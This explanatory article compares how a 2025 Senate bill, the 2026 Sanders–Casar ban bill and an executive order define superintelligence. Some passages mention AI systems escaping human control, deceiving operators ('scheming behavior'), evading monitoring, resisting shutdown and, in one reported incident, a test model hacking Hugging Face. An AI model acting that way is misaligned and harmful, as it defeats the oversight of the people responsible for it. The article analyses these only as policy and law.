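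- Autonomy: it can operate effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- Performance: it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior.
- Self-modification: it could potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

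The performance condition is close to the parity definition but easier to meet, because it requires "most" domains or tasks instead of every task. A system could meet it by matching people in 11 of 20 domains, even if it did very badly in the other nine. The bill also doesn't specify which humans the system should be compared with.

The phrase "domains or tasks" allows two ways of counting, which can give different results. Suppose a system matches people at all 30 tasks in two large domains, and at none of the ten tasks spread across eight small ones. It matches them at 75% of the tasks but in only 20% of the domains. The mention of decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior may mean that a system must match people at these in particular, or only that an evaluator should include them in the count. On the stricter reading, a system that forgets everything its users teach it would probably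 not qualify.

Requiring autonomy as well as parity adds something only if the list of cognitive tasks is limited to short ones. If the list contained only one-hour tasks, a system might match an adult at all of them and still need a person to tell it what to do next. But an adult can also run a restaurant for ten years, so a system that matched adults at tasks of every length would already be autonomous.

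Self-modification adds the most to the requirement of matching an adult human. Adults cannot rewrite their own brains, so a system could match them at everything they do without being able to modify itself. But some adults are AI engineers. A system that matched the best of them could probably modify itself if it had access to its own code, while one that only matched a typical adult could not.

The condition also depends on the system's surroundings, since good safeguards could stop a modified system from escaping control. A model might meet the condition on a computer connected to the internet and fail it on an isolated one. The words "can easily be modified" make it harder to avoid the condition by isolating a model, because connecting a computer to the internet is easy. They would probably also cover a model whose weaknesses disappear when somebody improves the software around it, as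 with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

The bill's opening section describes AI as advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". "Virtually all" is broader than "most", so on the performance condition alone, the bill requires less of superintelligence than of human-level AI.

The duties in the U.S. Senate bill apply to developers of any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (basic steps of arithmetic), whether or not the system meets this definition. A company using 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach that threshold in about 116 days. Developers would have to take part in the testing program and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The fine for refusing, or for releasing a system without complying, would be at least $1 million per day.

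This limit measures the computing used to train a system, not what the system can do. A system that matched adults at every cognitive task would be exempt if its training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, while a useless system that took 2 × 10²⁶ would be covered. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different rule, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

The definition of superintelligence matters for the program's research. Officials would help Congress determine whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would develop options for preventing or managing this, possibly including nationalization. A definition that was too broad or too narrow would lead to a misdirected report rather than a prison sentence.

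### "Match or exceed", or just "exceeds"?

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a new cabinet-level department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

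*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September 2026, gives one of the sponsors' two descriptions of the ban. In it, Sanders and Casar define artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Much of this wording also appears in the 2025 bill, so they probably adapted it from there. But they left out the bill's requirement that a system also be autonomous and able to modify itself.

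The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23. Their release that day refers instead to AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance "across most domains". The release appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

News reports from that day also use "exceeds". The sponsors gave the bill first to the Associated Press, whose story ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses the phrase "exceeds human cognition across domains". The bill as introduced therefore probably sets the higher standard. But these are all summaries, and they differ in how many domains they mention. A court would apply the exact words of the statute, including any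 definitions the summaries leave out.

The invented machines below show which systems the change in wording would affect. There are 20 domains, and humans score 50 in each.

| Machine's scores | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | "Exceeds" across most domains | Parity definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in all 20 | Banned | Allowed | Meets it |
| 51 in 11, 50 in 9 | Banned | Banned | Meets it |
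| 90 in 11, 10 in 9 | Banned | Banned | Fails |
| 90 in 8, 10 in 12 | Banned if 8 is "a broad range" | Allowed | Fails |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" exempts a machine that only equals people. The change from "a broad range" to "most" exempts a machine that beats people in fewer than half of the domains. Neither version requires a machine to match people at every cognitive task, so the ban would cover some systems that don't meet the parity definition.

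The word "exceeds" also doesn't make the bill's test a superiority definition, because it doesn't specify how large the lead must be. A lead of one point in 11 domains would be enough. But the description in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* requires a significant lead.

Evaluators would struggle to tell a machine that matches people from one that slightly exceeds them. Suppose they test a machine that equals people in all 20 domains. Luck will put it slightly ahead in some domains and slightly behind in others, like 20 tosses of a coin. If there are no ties, it has about a 41% chance of coming out ahead in 11 or more. Evaluators could require a lead too large to be luck, but then the result would depend more on the margin they chose than on whether the statute says "match" or "exceed".

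The choice of reference human would matter more still, and none of these descriptions of the bill settles it.

### The ability to disempower humanity

In the early summary, the ban also covers any system that could plan and carry out a way to take power from humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government, regardless of how its scores compare with a person's. A system needs to meet only one of the two tests, whereas the 2025 bill requires all three of its conditions.

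The alternative test could cover a system with a limited range of skills. A system that was excellent at hacking, persuasion and military planning but unable to teach a child fractions would not meet the parity definition, and it might match people in too few domains to meet the bill's performance test. The ban would still apply if the system could take control away from humanity. This partly answers the objection that a law about superintelligence would miss dangerous narrow systems. The test would still miss a program that could only design a virus, because somebody else would have to make and release it.

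The wording of this test also changed. The release in Orlando Advocate adds the ability to destroy humanity, and it mentions overthrowing the federal government but not undermining it. This omission narrows the test considerably, because a program that flooded an election with convincing lies might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

Nobody can safely test the whole ability, since a successful test would be a catastrophe. Evaluators would have to test parts of it, such as breaking into computers or persuading people to help, and estimate what a system could do by combining them. They would also have to decide what equipment to assume the system has. A model connected to bank accounts, laboratories and thousands of other computers has many more ways to execute a plan than the same model would if it could only print text on a screen.

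The bill has a lower tier for systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams reports that Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

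This tier could cover systems that fall outside the definition of superintelligence. For example, a poker program that bluffs deceives its opponents but has no wider abilities. Legislators could exclude it by limiting the rule to deception about a system's abilities or goals. The 2025 bill does something similar by defining "scheming behavior" as deception of a system's human designers or operators.

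### An executive order that renames AI

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times, which printed the full text, describes the change as an attempt to improve public perceptions of AI and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on the technology.

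The order defines "Super Intelligence" the same way that an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), defines "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments".

An ice cream shop could meet this definition with a very simple program. Suppose the program studies last summer's sales and finds that they follow the formula

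tubs sold = 20 + 5 × temperature in °C.

For a day at 30°C, the program predicts sales of 170 tubs, and the shop orders that many. The program is machine-based, a person set its objective, and its prediction affects a real environment, the shop's freezer. It is therefore "Super Intelligence" under the order, although a person could do the same calculation by hand.

The order's definition, like Zenil's test, doesn't mention human performance. But the definition is broad enough to cover software that has been in use for decades, while Zenil's test requires flawless abstraction and prediction, and perhaps no machine will ever pass it.

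Mondaq points out that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording, and an act of Congress could replace the definition. The order's immediate effect is on language. For example, an agency describing the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in a report would have to explain that artificial superintelligence is Super Intelligence with three additional characteristics.

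The confusion has already affected public debate. Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people. Common Dreams quotes both men and observes that Trump seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning in the field. When Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang later warned, "Superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he wasn't using the word as Trump does, as a new name for AI.

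The problem could also affect diplomacy, because the Sanders–Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. If American officials used the order's definition, such an agreement would prohibit spam filters, so negotiators would need to write their own definition into any treaty.

### The 60-day deadline

The order treats its definition as temporary. It gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence. He must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. He must also list the changes that other statutes would need and recommend any further presidential action.

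Kratsios has to submit the proposal to the president, but the order does not require either of them to publish it, so he could meet the deadline without the text becoming public. The proposal would not change the law unless Congress passed it.

The new definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities described in the order's first section. These include amplifying human ingenuity and helping Americans achieve "what was previously impossible" in science, medicine and nearly every other domain. They mostly describe what people can do with AI rather than what AI can do alone. A definition based on them might classify a system by how much it improves a scientist's work. A microscope also improves a scientist's work, so the drafters would need another requirement to exclude ordinary tools.

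The order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever they lawfully can. A stricter definition, limited to the most capable systems, would also leave agencies without an approved term for the rest. A definition broad enough to cover all of them would make the term no more informative about a system's abilities than "AI" is.

### Three systems under the three texts

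The table below compares the copy of AlphaZero that plays chess, GPT-6 Astra, and a hypothetical system that exactly equals an adult at every cognitive task. The 2026 bill has two rows because its sponsors gave two descriptions.

| Text | AlphaZero (chess) | GPT-6 Astra | Exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill | No | Unclear | Yes, if it could modify itself and escape control |
| 2026 bill, early September | No | Probably, if the bar is a typical adult | Yes |
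| 2026 bill, September 23 | No | Arguably, if the bar is a typical adult | No, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The copy of AlphaZero trained on chess is far better than any person at the game, but neither bill covers it because chess is only one domain. Nobody could easily modify it to write a contract. The order does cover it, because it makes decisions in a virtual environment, the chessboard.

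Astra is harder to classify. Current systems probably match a typical adult at most tasks, which would satisfy the performance condition in the 2025 bill and the early description of the 2026 bill. The case that they match skilled professionals is much weaker. The 2025 bill also requires autonomy and the potential to escape human control. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that current systems could not evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough to cause a loss of control. It also notes that AI systems help to build their successors but have not yet built one without people.

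On the other hand, an AI model being tested at OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cites the incident as an example of systems acting autonomously. The bill requires only that a system could "potentially" have the capacity to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control. Because of those two qualifications, lawyers could argue either way about whether a system fits the description.

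A system that exactly matches an adult human at every cognitive task is superintelligent under the parity definition, but it would be legal under the later description of the 2026 bill. One copy would probably not meet the disempowerment test either, since no single adult has come close to disempowering humanity, but thousands of fast copies might. Whether the system is legal could therefore depend on whether an evaluator tests one copy or all the copies its owner could run.

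### How low should the legal threshold be?

A low threshold gives a government time to act before a system becomes dangerous. A paper published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) assumes it will take years to build the institutions needed to govern transformative AI. If so, society cannot wait until the dangerous capabilities exist to start building them. The 2025 bill, for example, allows 90 days to set up the testing program and 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which Congress would then have to debate and pass.

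The faster AI improves, the lower a law's threshold has to be to give regulators time to prepare. For illustration, suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete projects that take a skilled person 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, and regulators need three years to prepare. If the length of project that AI can handle doubles every year, it will double three times in those three years, so regulators must start when AI can handle 128-hour projects. If it doubles every six months, they must start at 16 hours.

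Another reason to prefer "match" to "exceed" is that a system could be run as many fast copies. A law that required better-than-human performance on each task might never apply to a system that only equalled people, however much work its copies did.

The main objection is that a low threshold may cover products already on sale. Sanders announced his proposal the day OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president said the model might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If it does, Astra would probably "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains, and a permanent ban with that wording could outlaw a product that people were already using. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is true of weaker systems, but the strongest ones could still be banned.

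A broad ban would also hinder research. Casar himself hopes that AI will bring "medical breakthroughs", and general models can help with that work. Developers would face prison under a standard that, as Outlook India notes, has no universally agreed technical threshold. Even some people who share the sponsors' concerns hesitate. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

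These arguments conflict less if the consequences of crossing a threshold are mild. A low bar makes more sense for testing than for a ban, because testing a harmless system wastes some time and money, while banning it gives up something useful. The 2025 bill follows this pattern, since its broad definition of superintelligence leads only to research. The 2026 bill would pause advanced AI development until the new department had written safety rules, and would then require approval before deployment. Those measures could provide the early action that supporters want, even if the permanent ban applied only to systems well above human level.
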